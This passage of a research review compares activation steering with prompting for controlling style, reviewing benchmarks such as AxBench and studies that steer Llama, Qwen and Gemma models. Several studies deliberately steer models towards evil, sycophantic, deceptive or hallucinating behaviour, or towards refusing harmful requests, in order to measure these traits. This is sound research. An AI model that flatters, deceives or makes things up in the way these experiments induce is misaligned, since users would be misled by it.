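The theorem does not show that steering can reproduce a prompt's effect on a complete answer, for three reasons. First, a layer has many attention heads that must all share one vector, though each may need a different one. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that there may be no vector that suits every head. Second, a real prompt changes activations from the first layer onwards, so later layers receive different queries and contexts, whereas the theorem holds these fixed. Third, the model generates each word from the text so far, so once the steered model produces a word that the prompted model would not have, the two are continuing different texts.

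The construction also requires knowing the prompt token's activation, so someone must already have written the prompt and run it. The resulting vector changes with the prompt, the context and the query, whereas a difference in means stays the same for every question. Zhu and Zhu compared the two vectors in OLMo 3 7B for a prompt about safety and found that they pointed partly in the same direction at all the layers tested, which loosely links the theory to ordinary style vectors.

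The researchers draw a practical idea from the theorem. A prompt comes at the beginning and still affects everything after it, so perhaps a vector can too. They work out how much stronger steering at one token must be to replace steering at many:

λ for one token = λ for many × total attention weight of the many / attention weight of the one

If two tokens receive a quarter and three quarters of the attention, steering only the first requires four times the strength needed when steering both. The match is close only if the vector barely changes the attention weights. In one example, steering just the last token of a dangerous request made the model begin with "Sorry", and it went on to refuse without further steering. In benchmarks, such brief steering often kept much of the effect of steering throughout.

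How brief steering can have a lasting effect is unclear. It may leave the model in a different internal state, or it may only change the first words, which then influence the rest as any text would. The refusal fits the second explanation well. But the effect does not always last. Steering only the first token often failed in Scalena and colleagues' experiments.

### Supplying a prompt's contents directly to attention

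If a prompt works through keys and values, software can supply these without putting any text in the prompt. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Inception*, run a short description such as "extraverted" through the model, store the resulting keys and values, and let selected attention heads read them alongside the conversation. The method rests on an exact way of splitting attention:

output = context's share × context's average value + stored text's share × stored text's average value

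The shares are proportional to the total weights. In the earlier example, the two original tokens have a total weight of 2 and an average value of 1, and the prompt token has a weight of 2 and a value of 5. Each side gets half, so the output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, as before. Unlike ordinary prompting, Liu and colleagues' method divides each total weight by the number of tokens that contribute to it, so a few stored tokens can still have a noticeable effect on the output in a long conversation.

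Unlike a constant vector, the stored text affects each token by a different amount, because its share of attention depends on the query. Heyman and Vandeputte found the same uneven pattern in real prompts. The method is also more selective than a prompt, since the software attaches the text at only a few layers (five of 48 in Qwen3-30B-A3B). In tests of personality traits on two models, it beat constant vectors every time and beat prompting in two of four comparisons.

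Liu and colleagues also asked models to change style halfway through a conversation, where the earlier replies pull a prompted model back towards the old style. On Qwen3, the stored text changed the style most clearly, scoring 0.82, compared with 0.53 for a constant vector and 0.44 for a prompt. However, an LLM judge rated the quality of its responses at 7.75, compared with 8.54 for the prompt. On a Llama model, the constant vector changed the style slightly more than the stored text did.

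Steering can also act on the prompt's stored keys and values. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) describes a method that edits a token's value to get the same effect as changing its attention weight. The edit happens once, while the model reads the prompt. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) explains steering only the prompt's tokens as an indirect edit of their keys and values. In its experiment, this disturbed the pattern of attention much less than steering the whole sequence did.

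All of these methods bring steering closer to prompting, but they need someone to describe the style or find a text that shows it, as do vectors taken from the end of a prompt.

### Whether a prompt can reproduce steering

The reverse question, whether a prompt can reproduce the effect of steering, has a clearer answer. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that a steered activation almost never equals the activation that any prompt would produce. A model can take in only a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Each prompt produces one point in the space of activations, with gaps between the points. Adding a vector moves an activation away from its point, and the probability that it lands exactly on another one is zero.

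The proof covers difference-in-means vectors as well as random ones. Someone could deliberately choose a vector that reproduces the activation from another prompt, but the activations would almost certainly separate again at the next token. This is consistent with Zhu and Zhu's theorem because Mishra and colleagues compare complete activations, while Zhu and Zhu match only the output of one attention head. That output is an average, and many different sets of activations have the same average.

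The theorem does not confirm Turner and colleagues' suspicion that steering can elicit writing that no prompt can. It shows that steering puts the model in states it would not otherwise reach, which could as easily make the text worse as better. It rules out only exact matches between steered and prompted activations, and activations that differ slightly can still lead to the same words. The researchers leave near matches to future work, and their proof does not allow for the rounding of numbers in a compressed model. A prompt can also produce a given text by another route, such as asking the model to copy it.

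### Prompts and vectors as changes in belief

Steering and prompting can have the same effect on a model's behaviour even if they work differently inside the model. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) describes both as ways of changing the probability a model assigns to a concept, such as "this speaker is a narcissist". The paper calls this probability a belief. Steering changes the prior probability, which is the model's belief before it sees any evidence, while examples in the prompt are the evidence.

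The account uses log odds, the logarithm of the probability that the concept applies divided by the probability that it does not. On this scale, the effects simply add up:

log odds = b + k × λ + g × Nᵖ

Here b is the starting point, k is the effect of one unit of steering, N is the number of examples, and g scales their effect. The exponent p is below 1 because each additional example adds less than the one before.

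Suppose b = −4, k = 2, g = 1 and p = 0.5. Without steering or examples, the log odds are −4 and the probability is 2%. Sixteen examples add √16 = 4 to the log odds, which raises the probability to 50%. One unit of steering with four examples also gives 50%, since 2 + √4 = 4, so the steering replaces 12 examples. With no examples, raising λ from 0 to 1 increases the probability by 10 percentage points, from 2% to 12%, but raising it from 2 to 3 increases it by 38, from 50% to 88%. A steady increase in λ can therefore seem to do little and then suddenly change the answer. This may be why the desserts in Subramani and colleagues' example stayed bland until λ reached 1.5.

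Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B with five personas, including a narcissist and a moral nihilist. They gave the model up to 128 examples, steered it by various amounts, and had it say yes or no to statements that such a person might agree with. They estimated b, k, g and p from part of the data and used the formula to predict the rest. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples the model needed before the persona's answer became the more likely one, with a correlation of 0.97.

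This is strong evidence that prompts and vectors can substitute for each other and add to each other, at least for yes-or-no answers. It is weaker evidence about style, because a persona question has two possible answers and the model answers with one token, while a formal letter can be more or less formal in every sentence. The formula fits average behaviour better than individual answers, and it fails when λ is very large. It also doesn't account for incoherent text that is neither narcissistic nor modest. Steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini.

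Mishra and colleagues object that the two methods cannot be equivalent if steering leads to activations that no set of examples can produce. They are right about the mechanism, but the formula predicts only answers, and different activations can give the same answer with the same probability. The belief account is best read as a description of how behaviour changes, and measurements of activations and attention are needed to explain what happens inside the model.

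### Why a close match may not mean better text

Heyman and Vandeputte found that the vector closest to a good prompt's activations does not always produce the best text. They trained some replacement models to match a prompt's activations and others only to make the prompted answer probable. The models trained on the answer usually followed formatting instructions more often, but matching the activations worked better for personas.

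Matching another method's effect can also reproduce its faults. Zhu and Zhu point out that if brief steering perfectly imitated steering throughout an answer, it might also imitate the loss of accuracy. Steering that reproduced the effect of a clumsy prompt would likewise produce clumsy text. None of the formulas contains a term for fluency, relevance or how much a reader likes the result, so only comparing the models' outputs can show which method produces better writing.

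## Experiments scored by style classifiers

A style classifier is a program that scores how strongly a text shows a given style. Classifiers can score thousands of answers with little effort, so researchers often use them to compare steered and prompted text. Konen and colleagues did so in one of the first studies to steer a model larger than GPT-2. Their model, Alpaca-7B, is small and old by current standards, and their comparison with prompting was brief.

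### The first test of style vectors

Besides the Yelp reviews, Konen and colleagues used two collections of English text. GoEmotions contains Reddit comments labelled from a set of 27 emotions, and they kept about 5,000 that clearly fitted one of six basic emotions. The Shakespeare collection pairs 18,395 original sentences with modern versions.

AUC measured how well a classifier could recognise a style from the model's activations. For the Yelp reviews, it is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive review higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1. The AUC for these reviews was at least 0.97 from layer three onwards. It peaked at 0.96 for Shakespearean versus modern English and was about 0.90 for the six emotions.

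To test the steering itself, the researchers gave Alpaca 99 questions and requests. Fifty were factual, such as "What is the boiling point of water in Fahrenheit?" The other 49 were subjective, such as "What do German bread rolls taste like?", although this list also included how caterpillars turn into butterflies, which is closer to a factual question. For the prompted answers, they added their standard sentence, "Write the answer in a positive manner", replacing "positive" with "negative", "angry" and so on for the other styles. VADER, a rule-based program for analysing sentiment, scored the answers for positive and negative style. A neural network trained to recognise emotions scored them for the other styles.

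Steering changed both sentiment and emotion in answers to the subjective questions, and it worked better towards positive than towards negative style. It hardly changed the scores for factual questions, which Konen and colleagues welcome because a chatbot should stay neutral when answering them. The added sentence barely changed sentiment but had a much larger effect on emotion, so Alpaca could follow this kind of instruction. The effect on sentiment may have been small because "in a negative manner" is a less natural request than "in an angry manner". The experiment shows a clear advantage for steering only on sentiment, and only compared with this one sentence.

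The sample answers show that the scores could reflect changes in content as well as style. When asked how to respond to a rude customer, the model apologised and offered to help if steered towards joy. If steered towards anger, it said that it understood the customer's frustration but insisted on respect. These two answers differ in manner but have roughly the same content. The answers to a request for a holiday anecdote, however, differ in their events as much as in their style. The model described a happy family trip to the beach when steered towards positive style, and invented a holiday with racist abuse and a physical attack when steered towards negative style.

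The description of the happy holiday also included "delicious food", although the prompt was not about meals. Like the food in the 1980 family day, this probably comes from the restaurant reviews used to build the vector. The bias may have raised the vector's score, since a program that counts positive words is likely to include "delicious".

The amount of data mattered too. When Konen and colleagues built emotion vectors from the activations of only 89 comments, the answers leaned towards joy, and steering towards disgust had no visible effect. Vectors built from all the selected comments worked much better.

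Their evidence for Shakespearean style consists of sample answers, including a definition of happiness in which the soul "duly commends itself to the Lord". In *DRESSing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of style more thoroughly, with one set of questions for Shakespearean English and another for the style of the classical Chinese novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. They had GPT-4 rewrite the literary answers in ordinary modern language, so that each pair differed mainly in style. Their method uses several directions instead of one, adds them only in the attention heads that best distinguish the two versions, and adjusts each direction's strength for every token. It outperformed prompting overall in tests of style, fluency and preservation of meaning.

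### Is λ smoother than "very"?

Konen and colleagues argue that steering gives smoother control than prompting, which moves in steps from "positive" to "very positive". Their experiment did not test this, because it prompted for each style at only one strength. It therefore had no range of prompted answers to compare with the steered answers at different λ values.

They also present a headphone review as an example of steering towards negative sentiment, but the text becomes more positive as λ increases, so the label is probably wrong. The effect grows unevenly, although λ rises in nearly equal steps. At λ = 0 the reviewer is "very pleased" with the headphones, and at λ = 0.6 the text has hardly changed. At λ = 1.2 it becomes more enthusiastic, and at λ = 1.9 it only repeats the word "great".

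A fair test would need several prompts for different strengths of the style, chosen as carefully as the values of λ, and a way to measure that strength in the finished text. It would also need new questions for the final comparison and a check that the answers stay relevant. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2024) came much closer to such a test in *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs*. They asked for ten levels of anger, happiness, formality, understandability and conciseness, with 300 questions written for each property.

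For the prompts, they wrote phrases such as "slightly relaxed" and "extremely enraged". For steering, they extracted a direction for each property from the model's activations and varied its strength. They considered 20 phrases or strengths and used a separate set of questions to choose the sequence that gave the most even steps, so that both methods could be calibrated.

GPT-4 then compared pairs of answers and chose, for example, the angrier one. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, the system used for chess players, in which a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning a comparison. Human choices matched the ratings closely. The researchers measured conciseness by counting words.

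The table shows two measures, averaged over the three models tested with both methods (Mistral-7B and the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2). Lower is better for both. The error is the distance between the average strength of the answers and the strength requested. The variation is how much answers to different questions differed when the same strength was requested.

| Property | Error, prompting | Error, steering | Variation, prompting | Variation, steering |
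|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.74 | 1.53 | 0.83 | 1.07 |
| Happiness | 0.60 | 1.46 | 1.06 | 2.05 |
| Formality | 1.22 | 1.94 | 1.19 | 1.51 |
| Understandability | 2.29 | 1.65 | 1.57 | 1.95 |
| Conciseness | 1.24 | 1.35 | 3.30 | 0.86 |

Prompting was more accurate for anger, happiness and formality on all three models. Steering was more accurate for understandability on two of them, and it controlled answer length far more consistently. Neither method was clearly better at keeping answers relevant to the question.

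Konen and colleagues were right that ordinary degree words give poor control over the strength of a style. When Zhou and colleagues used a fixed list running from "extremely not" to "extremely", GPT-4's error for formality rose from 0.73 to 1.75. The better phrases were not obvious, and they differed between models. Phrases chosen with other models gave GPT-4 an error of 1.29. Prompting can therefore be about as smooth as steering or smoother, but only after someone has calibrated the wording for the model in use, as steering requires for λ.

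The test does not cover strengths between the ten levels. λ may still have an advantage there, but it is unclear how often anyone would notice such a small difference in the text.

### Later comparisons on sentiment, formality and personality

Calculating the steering strength for each input helped only slightly with sentiment. Zhang, Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 continue the openings of 1,000 negative film reviews in a positive style, and scored the continuations with a sentiment classifier. They compared per-input steering with a prompt that asked for the positive style directly, and with a fixed vector made from a pair of opposing prompts, as Turner and colleagues did.

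| Method | Success, chat model | Perplexity, chat model | Success, base model | Perplexity, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 52.8% | 2.7 | 47.8% | 3.7 |
| Fixed vector | 42.4% | 24.9 | 45.5% | 3.7 |
| Strength set for each input | 55.7% | 5.1 | 48.3% | 4.0 |

The adaptive method beat the prompt by 2.9 percentage points on the chat model and 0.5 on the base model, but with 1,000 reviews, gaps this small could be chance. Its text also had higher perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for another language model to predict. Lower perplexity usually means more natural text. A second version of the method, trained without checking that the example answers had the wanted sentiment, did worse than the prompt on both models. The fixed vector scored 10.4 points lower than the prompt on the chat model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also steered several properties together, but did not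 compare the results with a prompt that asked for all of them.

Scalena and colleagues compared steering for several properties at once with a stronger prompt, which contained an instruction and four examples. Mistral-7B already wrote formally by default, so a formality vector could change little. An informality vector could change more, and the informality score rose with λ. Steering and prompting differed most clearly when the task was to write informal text in another language. Prompting produced the right language but mostly not the informal style, even though the examples showed both. Steering with one vector for the language and another for informality achieved both, with little loss of fluency at well-chosen strengths. Using separate vectors may keep the more obvious property from overriding the other.

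Steering also seems to suit general dispositions better than the style of a specific person. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering scored 90.8 for personality traits, slightly above the 87.9 for a prompted Llama 3.1 8B, but only 51.4 for public figures, compared with 89.1 for prompting. The paper's explanation is that traits are tendencies the model already has, whereas imitating a public figure also requires knowledge that a vector cannot easily supply. Naming the person in a prompt can bring up many facts and habits at once.

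Better vectors may widen steering's lead over prompting for broad traits and emotions. The steering method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) beat prompting on tests of emotion and personality with all three models tested. It also beat every other steering method in those tests, including the difference in means, so older results with simple vectors may underestimate what steering can do.

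### Changing word probabilities instead of activations

Steering can also take place after the model has computed its logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (An, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents SWAI, a method that changes these scores directly and needs access only to the logits, not to the model's activations.

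The method starts by counting tokens in texts with the target style and in other texts. Each token receives a style score:

style score = (log odds in target texts − log odds in other texts) / standard error

The log odds measure how common the token is, and dividing by the standard error keeps rare tokens from getting high scores by chance. In news articles for learners of English, "people" and "very" are typical of the elementary level, while "individuals" is typical of the advanced level. In requests from Wikipedia editors, "Thanks" is typical of polite messages and "why" of impolite ones.

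At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable tokens and adds 1.5 to the logits of the half with the highest style scores. This multiplies their probabilities by about 4.5, before all probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. For example, if the target is elementary English and the model is choosing only between "people" at 20% and "individuals" at 80%, boosting "people" raises its value to 0.2 × 4.5 = 0.9 and its final probability to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. SWAI does not boost tokens outside the top 100, which keeps it from forcing in words that make no sense in the context.

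An and colleagues compared SWAI with prompts that asked the model to rewrite a text at a given reading level or degree of politeness. Each task had three possible targets, and GPT-4o judged which one the result matched.

| Task and model | Prompt | SWAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading level, Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1% | 84.5% |
| Reading level, Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9% | 71.1% |
| Politeness, Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7% | 77.2% |
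| Politeness, Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5% | 79.2% |

These are the largest wins over prompting among the comparisons scored by style classifiers, but prompting was unlikely to work well because both models were base models, trained to continue text and not to follow instructions. On reading level, prompting did about as well as guessing among three options, so the request probably had no effect. A chat model might respond quite differently to the same prompts. An and colleagues also did not compare SWAI with activation steering.

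SWAI's effect does seem to come from its style scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the tokens and kept everything else the same, accuracy on reading level fell by 28 to 46 percentage points, depending on the level. Like λ, the amount SWAI adds to the logits can be too large. Adding 1.0 gave 64.7% accuracy on reading level and adding 1.5 gave 84.5%, but larger additions reduced accuracy. With the larger model, SWAI's output was more fluent than the prompt's for reading level (perplexity of 8.9 against 12.0) but less fluent for politeness (25.9 against 18.6).

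### What a high style score can hide

A text can score well for style and still be useless. Konen and colleagues' trained vectors appeared to steer four of the six emotions successfully, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that most of those produced with λ at 0.75 or above were not proper sentences and mainly repeated words connected with the emotion. Scalena and colleagues' classifier likewise labelled a text beginning "Upon having having having" as formal. It also gave that label to the plainly informal "Wanna go on a trip w me? Heck yeah!"

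Perplexity catches some of these failures, but the result depends on what text the measuring model predicts. Scalena and colleagues measured it with a model that had just seen Italian examples, and nonsense made of Italian words scored as far more natural than a fluent English sentence.

A style classifier also does not measure whether an answer does what the user asked. In Scalena and colleagues' formality test, one input was "Ask if they wanna go somewhere with you." The prompted model was told to rewrite the sentence and did. The steered model was given only the sentence and replied to it, in one case with "They wanna go with ya? Let's go!" The classifier scored both outputs for formality. SWAI's sample texts about the Amazon have a similar problem. The elementary one places rainforests in Africa and then in "other parts of Africa", and the intermediate one drifts from the forest to the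 company.

Using an LLM judge instead of a specialised classifier makes the score depend on how researchers word the judge's instructions. *A Universal Vibe?* (2026), a study of informal style in several languages, tested this on 120 texts by having the judge score their formality under three versions of the instructions. The scores agreed well, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.94, and 89% of texts changed by less than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other 11% changed by at least 0.2, which is a reason to be careful with small differences between steering and prompting.

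Readers may also perceive less of a style than the score suggests. Three people judging the reading level of SWAI's texts correctly identified 78% of elementary texts, 63% of intermediate texts and 73% of advanced texts. They could clearly recognise the effect, but were less accurate than GPT-4o, whose overall accuracy was 84.5%.

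## Benchmarks that score style and text quality together

Whether steering beats prompting can depend on how much loss of text quality the researchers accept. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte steered Qwen2.5-7B towards three traits: evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). LLM judges scored each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. At a coherence of 80, a difference-in-means steering vector scored 74.8 for the traits, slightly more than the 71.6 from prompting. But the prompted answers were more coherent, and when the steering strength λ was low enough to match their coherence, the vector scored only 34.8.

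A style or trait score on its own favours steering, because a researcher can raise the steering strength λ until just before the text becomes incoherent. Prompting has no equivalent setting, and it rarely makes a model write nonsense. Tests that also measure quality remove this advantage. Some compare the methods at equal coherence, some rule out any λ that lowers the model's accuracy too much, and some combine several scores into one.

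### How AxBench works

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built *AXBENCH*, a benchmark that merges three scores, to compare steering with prompting and fine-tuning on long answers. They used two layers in each of two Google Gemma-2 models, which have 2 and 9 billion weights. They gave each combination of model and layer its own set of 500 concepts from a public list of labels for sparse autoencoder features. A concept can be a thing, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, or a property of the text, such as code with syntax errors.

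For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and Gemma wrote 72 ordinary answers to other requests. Most of the steering methods learned from these 144 examples. The examples are not an ideal contrast for a difference in means, because the resulting vector can also pick up general differences between GPT-4o-mini's prose and Gemma's.

To test a vector, Wu and colleagues gave the steered model ten everyday requests per concept and generated answers at 14 steering strengths. They used five of the requests to choose the best strength and the other five to calculate the final score. For the prompted answers, a language model wrote a separate prompt for each concept, which makes the comparison harder for steering than Konen and colleagues' stock sentence did.

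An LLM judge then gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three questions: how well it includes the concept, how relevant it is to the request, and how fluent it is. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency), or 0 if any of the three is 0

If a steered answer strongly expresses the target concept and addresses the request but keeps repeating the same words, it gets 2 points for the concept, 2 for relevance and 0 for fluency. The arithmetic mean would be a fairly high 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0.

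| Answer | Concept | Relevance | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong concept, garbled text | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.33 | 0 |
| Strong concept, slightly awkward text | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Passable in every respect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because the judge gives only whole points, an answer scores either 0 or at least 1. The benchmark therefore works almost like a pass-or-fail test, and the average shows roughly what share of answers passed. If a method averages 0.178, at least 82% of its answers scored 0 on at least one of the three questions.

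### Simple vectors fall far behind

The difference-in-means method scored an average of 0.178 at layer 20 of the smaller model. The table shows the main results for layer 20 of both models. The last row comes from Heyman and Vandeputte, who tested their token-specific method on the same benchmark in 2026.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Difference in means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
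| ReFT-r1, a vector trained on the example answers | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.641 | 0.602 |
| Prompt | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Token-specific steering at every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

In 2025, a prompt scored about four times as high as the standard steering vector on the small model and more than three times as high on the larger one. The choice of layer explains some of this gap. At layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, the difference in means reached 0.297, still less than half the prompt's score on that subset. Prompting also gained much more from the larger model than LoRA or the trained vector did.

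Wu and colleagues also used the same vectors to detect whether a text contained a concept. The difference in means did this slightly better than a prompted language model, with an average AUC of 0.94 against 0.93. A direction can detect a concept reliably and still be poor for steering. A classifier's direction detected concepts as well as the difference in means did, but its average steering score was only 0.10, less than half that of the difference in means.

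Steering more strongly did not solve the problem, because answers became less relevant as λ increased for every steering method. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell, presumably because badly damaged text no longer expressed the concept.

### Token-specific steering overtakes the prompt

Heyman and Vandeputte's method learns how strongly to steer each token, to imitate how a prompt affects some tokens more than others. When it steered every layer, it beat prompting on both models because its responses included the concept more often, though they were somewhat less relevant. The table shows the average score for each of the judge's questions. Its overall scores for prompting differ slightly from those of Wu and colleagues.

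| Score | 2B, prompt | 2B, steering | 9B, prompt | 9B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | 0.719 | 1.064 | 1.055 | 1.202 |
| Relevance | 1.760 | 1.427 | 1.858 | 1.743 |
| Fluency | 1.072 | 1.042 | 1.132 | 1.096 |
| Overall | 0.720 | 0.871 | 1.054 | 1.120 |

The overall score gives the concept and relevance equal weight, so a user who mainly wants an answer to the question might still prefer prompting, especially on the small model. On the larger model, steering lost less relevance, but its lead over prompting was also smaller.

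Varying the strength between tokens accounted for less than half of the improvement over older vectors. Heyman and Vandeputte also trained constant vectors for every layer to reproduce the activations of a prompted model, and these scored 0.783 on the small model and 1.053 on the larger one. Setting a strength for each token raised these scores by 0.088 and 0.067. When they steered only one layer of the larger model, the constant and token-specific versions scored about the same, at 0.903 and 0.900. Learning from successful prompts and steering many layers seem to matter more than varying the strength.

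HyperSteer, an earlier trained network that produces the steering from a request and a written instruction, scored 0.742 on the small model and 1.091 on the larger one, slightly above prompting on both. Prompting therefore beat the steering methods of early 2025 on AxBench, but it no longer beats the best ones.

### A partial defence of sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders did even worse than the difference in means, partly because some features were mislabeled. If a feature labeled "baseball" actually represents sport in general, steering with it will often fail the test. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replaced the automatic labels with tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

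For each feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity in a post predicted whether the post had the tag. They dropped rare tags and features with little apparent influence on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches. They then steered Gemma-2-9B by fixing each feature at a high value, selecting the best value for each.

With tags from several of the websites, steering performed about as well as LoRA did in Wu and colleagues' tests. It nearly matched prompting on the concept score but remained behind on the overall score, despite the claim in the paper's subtitle that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines. Prompting also improved, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic labels. The researchers tested only the best matches they could find, whereas AxBench samples its concepts at random, so their results don't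 indicate how well an average feature would perform.

Jørgensen and Hansen also found faults in the judge. It sometimes gave a text that matched the label 0 points for the concept, and because the whole score is a harmonic mean, one such mistake reduces it to 0. In a small trial, Danish students gave somewhat higher marks than the judge on some questions, but there was no clear sign that the judge favoured one method over another.

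### From concepts to personality traits

Few of AxBench's targets are styles. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels lean towards individual words and miss more abstract properties. An answer about cooking pasta has to go off topic to mention the Golden Gate Bridge, but not to be polite, so AxBench may overstate how much a style vector would lower the relevance score. It may also understate how hard style is to control, because one mention of the bridge is enough to meet the judge's criterion, while a style has to continue from sentence to sentence.

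The personality traits in *Steer Like the LLM* are closer to style, because sycophancy affects the tone of a whole answer. But hallucination is not a style, and an evil answer differs in what it recommends as well as how it sounds. For each trait, the researchers generated ten answers to each of 20 questions, then compared the trait scores at the steering strength where steered and prompted answers were equally coherent.

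| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Constant vectors, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-specific, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Token-specific steering at every layer beat prompting on all three models, by about a point on the two Llama models and clearly on Qwen, where the prompt was least effective. As on AxBench, the simplest vector did badly, and constant and token-specific steering differed little when applied at every layer.

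The coherence judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 if it makes sense as a reply. Comparing the methods at equal coherence therefore rules out rambling and nonsense, but it does not show which method produced more accurate or better-written answers.

### Fifty behaviours on one scale

In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steering had a small advantage over prompting for personality traits. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) reports the same scores alongside text quality, which makes the advantage look much less attractive. The experiment covered 50 behaviours in five groups: personality traits, harmful tendencies such as deception, recognisable types such as pirates, style and formatting cues, and public figures. Bas and Novak steered Llama 3.1 8B at layer 15 with a difference in means, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 100.

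When Bas and Novak raised the steering strength λ from 1 to 20, most behaviours became stronger at first, peaked at a low or moderate λ and then faded. A few, mostly formatting cues, continued to benefit from stronger steering. Coherence and relevance fell from the beginning and approached zero at the highest strengths, so raising λ past a behaviour's peak weakened the behaviour and made the text worse.

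Across all the behaviours, steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance, compared with 78.6 for prompted Llama and 82.4 for a prompted version of GPT-4. For coherence, steering averaged 49.3 and prompting about 88. The steered answers for personality traits may have scored higher than these averages, but steering's three-point lead on the trait itself is unlikely to make up for losses of this size.

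Steering gave mixed results on style and formatting cues. It produced double spacing well, but it often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters. It was also much less effective for recognisable types such as a pirate, averaging 67.1 against 88.7 for prompting. This is one of the more relevant results for style, because playing a pirate is mainly a matter of speaking like one. The gap was even larger for public figures. The researchers attribute both gaps to the specific knowledge these roles require, such as a pirate's vocabulary.

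The groups did not rank in quite the same order in both tests. Personality traits reached lower peaks than pirates and similar types in the test of different strengths, but scored much higher in the final comparison. Public figures did badly in both. Bas and Novak tested only one layer of one model, and different behaviours may respond better at different depths.

They also found that the distance between the positive and negative activations did not predict how well a vector would steer, with a correlation of only −0.05. Using more examples did help. For a vegan persona, a vector built from a larger set could be applied more strongly before text quality collapsed, probably because averaging over more texts removed more noise.

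### Steering only the first tokens

If steering damages the text a little at every token, one remedy is to stop early. In October 2026, Zhu and Zhu compared steering throughout an answer with steering only the last token of the prompt, or that token and the next four. They tested four models, Qwen3 with 1.7 and 14 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 7 and 32 billion, on five tasks:

- **Safety:** refusing harmful requests.
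- **Sentiment:** replying positively to a negative text.
- **Politeness:** replying politely to an impolite text.
- **Boxed answer:** solving a mathematics problem and putting the final answer in a box.
- **Plain answer:** solving the problem and giving the final answer in plain text.

They measured whether the steered model could still solve problems, rather than rating its text. For the two formatting tasks, they counted correct answers to the mathematics problems. For the other three, they gave the model a separate set of difficult multiple-choice questions. They used 50 tuning examples to look for the layer and steering strength that had the greatest effect while keeping at least 80% of the unsteered model's accuracy. This is a generous limit, since a model that normally gets 60% of the questions right could fall to 48%.

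Steering only one or five tokens often kept much of the effect of steering throughout, and the models solved more problems than when steered throughout. Steering five tokens generally had a stronger effect than steering one but lowered accuracy somewhat. Steering throughout sometimes had an even stronger effect. The results were similar with a second method, which turns an activation towards the vector without changing its length. On OLMo 3 7B, the researchers also tried schedules that reduce λ gradually or set it automatically, including the one by Scalena and colleagues. Several had a stronger effect than brief steering, but none was consistently better on both effect and accuracy.

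Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and boxed answers, but steering was more effective for safety and plain answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that models already tend to put mathematical answers in a box, so an instruction to use plain text has to overcome that tendency, while an instruction to use a box does not. The vector for plain answers is the average activation with the plain-text instruction minus the average without it. Steering may have done better because λ can make the instruction's effect stronger than the words alone do.

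The researchers tuned the layer and strength for steering but did not tune the prompts, which were only one or two sentences long, such as "Respond politely and respectfully". A more forceful request for plain text might have closed the gap. Even these simple prompts worked well on sentiment and politeness, the two tasks that involve style. The accuracy scores come from other questions, so they give little evidence of how the polite replies read.

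In the formatting tasks, brief early steering still influenced the format of the final answer after the model had worked through a whole problem. This makes brief steering more promising for style, which also has to last, but the experiment did not measure whether a style fades over a long text.

### Summaries

Some kinds of damage are easier to see in a summary, because a reader can compare it with the original. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026) steered summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.6 and 70 billion weights. The targets were topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability. Of these, readability fits the definition of style best, since the same facts can appear in simple or difficult language.

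For sentiment, toxicity and readability, Braun and colleagues computed a difference in means from 100 pairs of texts, which a language model wrote to differ mainly in the target property. For topic, they contrasted descriptions of different topics. They varied the steering strength λ from −5 to 5 and assessed quality with measures including perplexity, repeated word pairs and similarity to human-written summaries.

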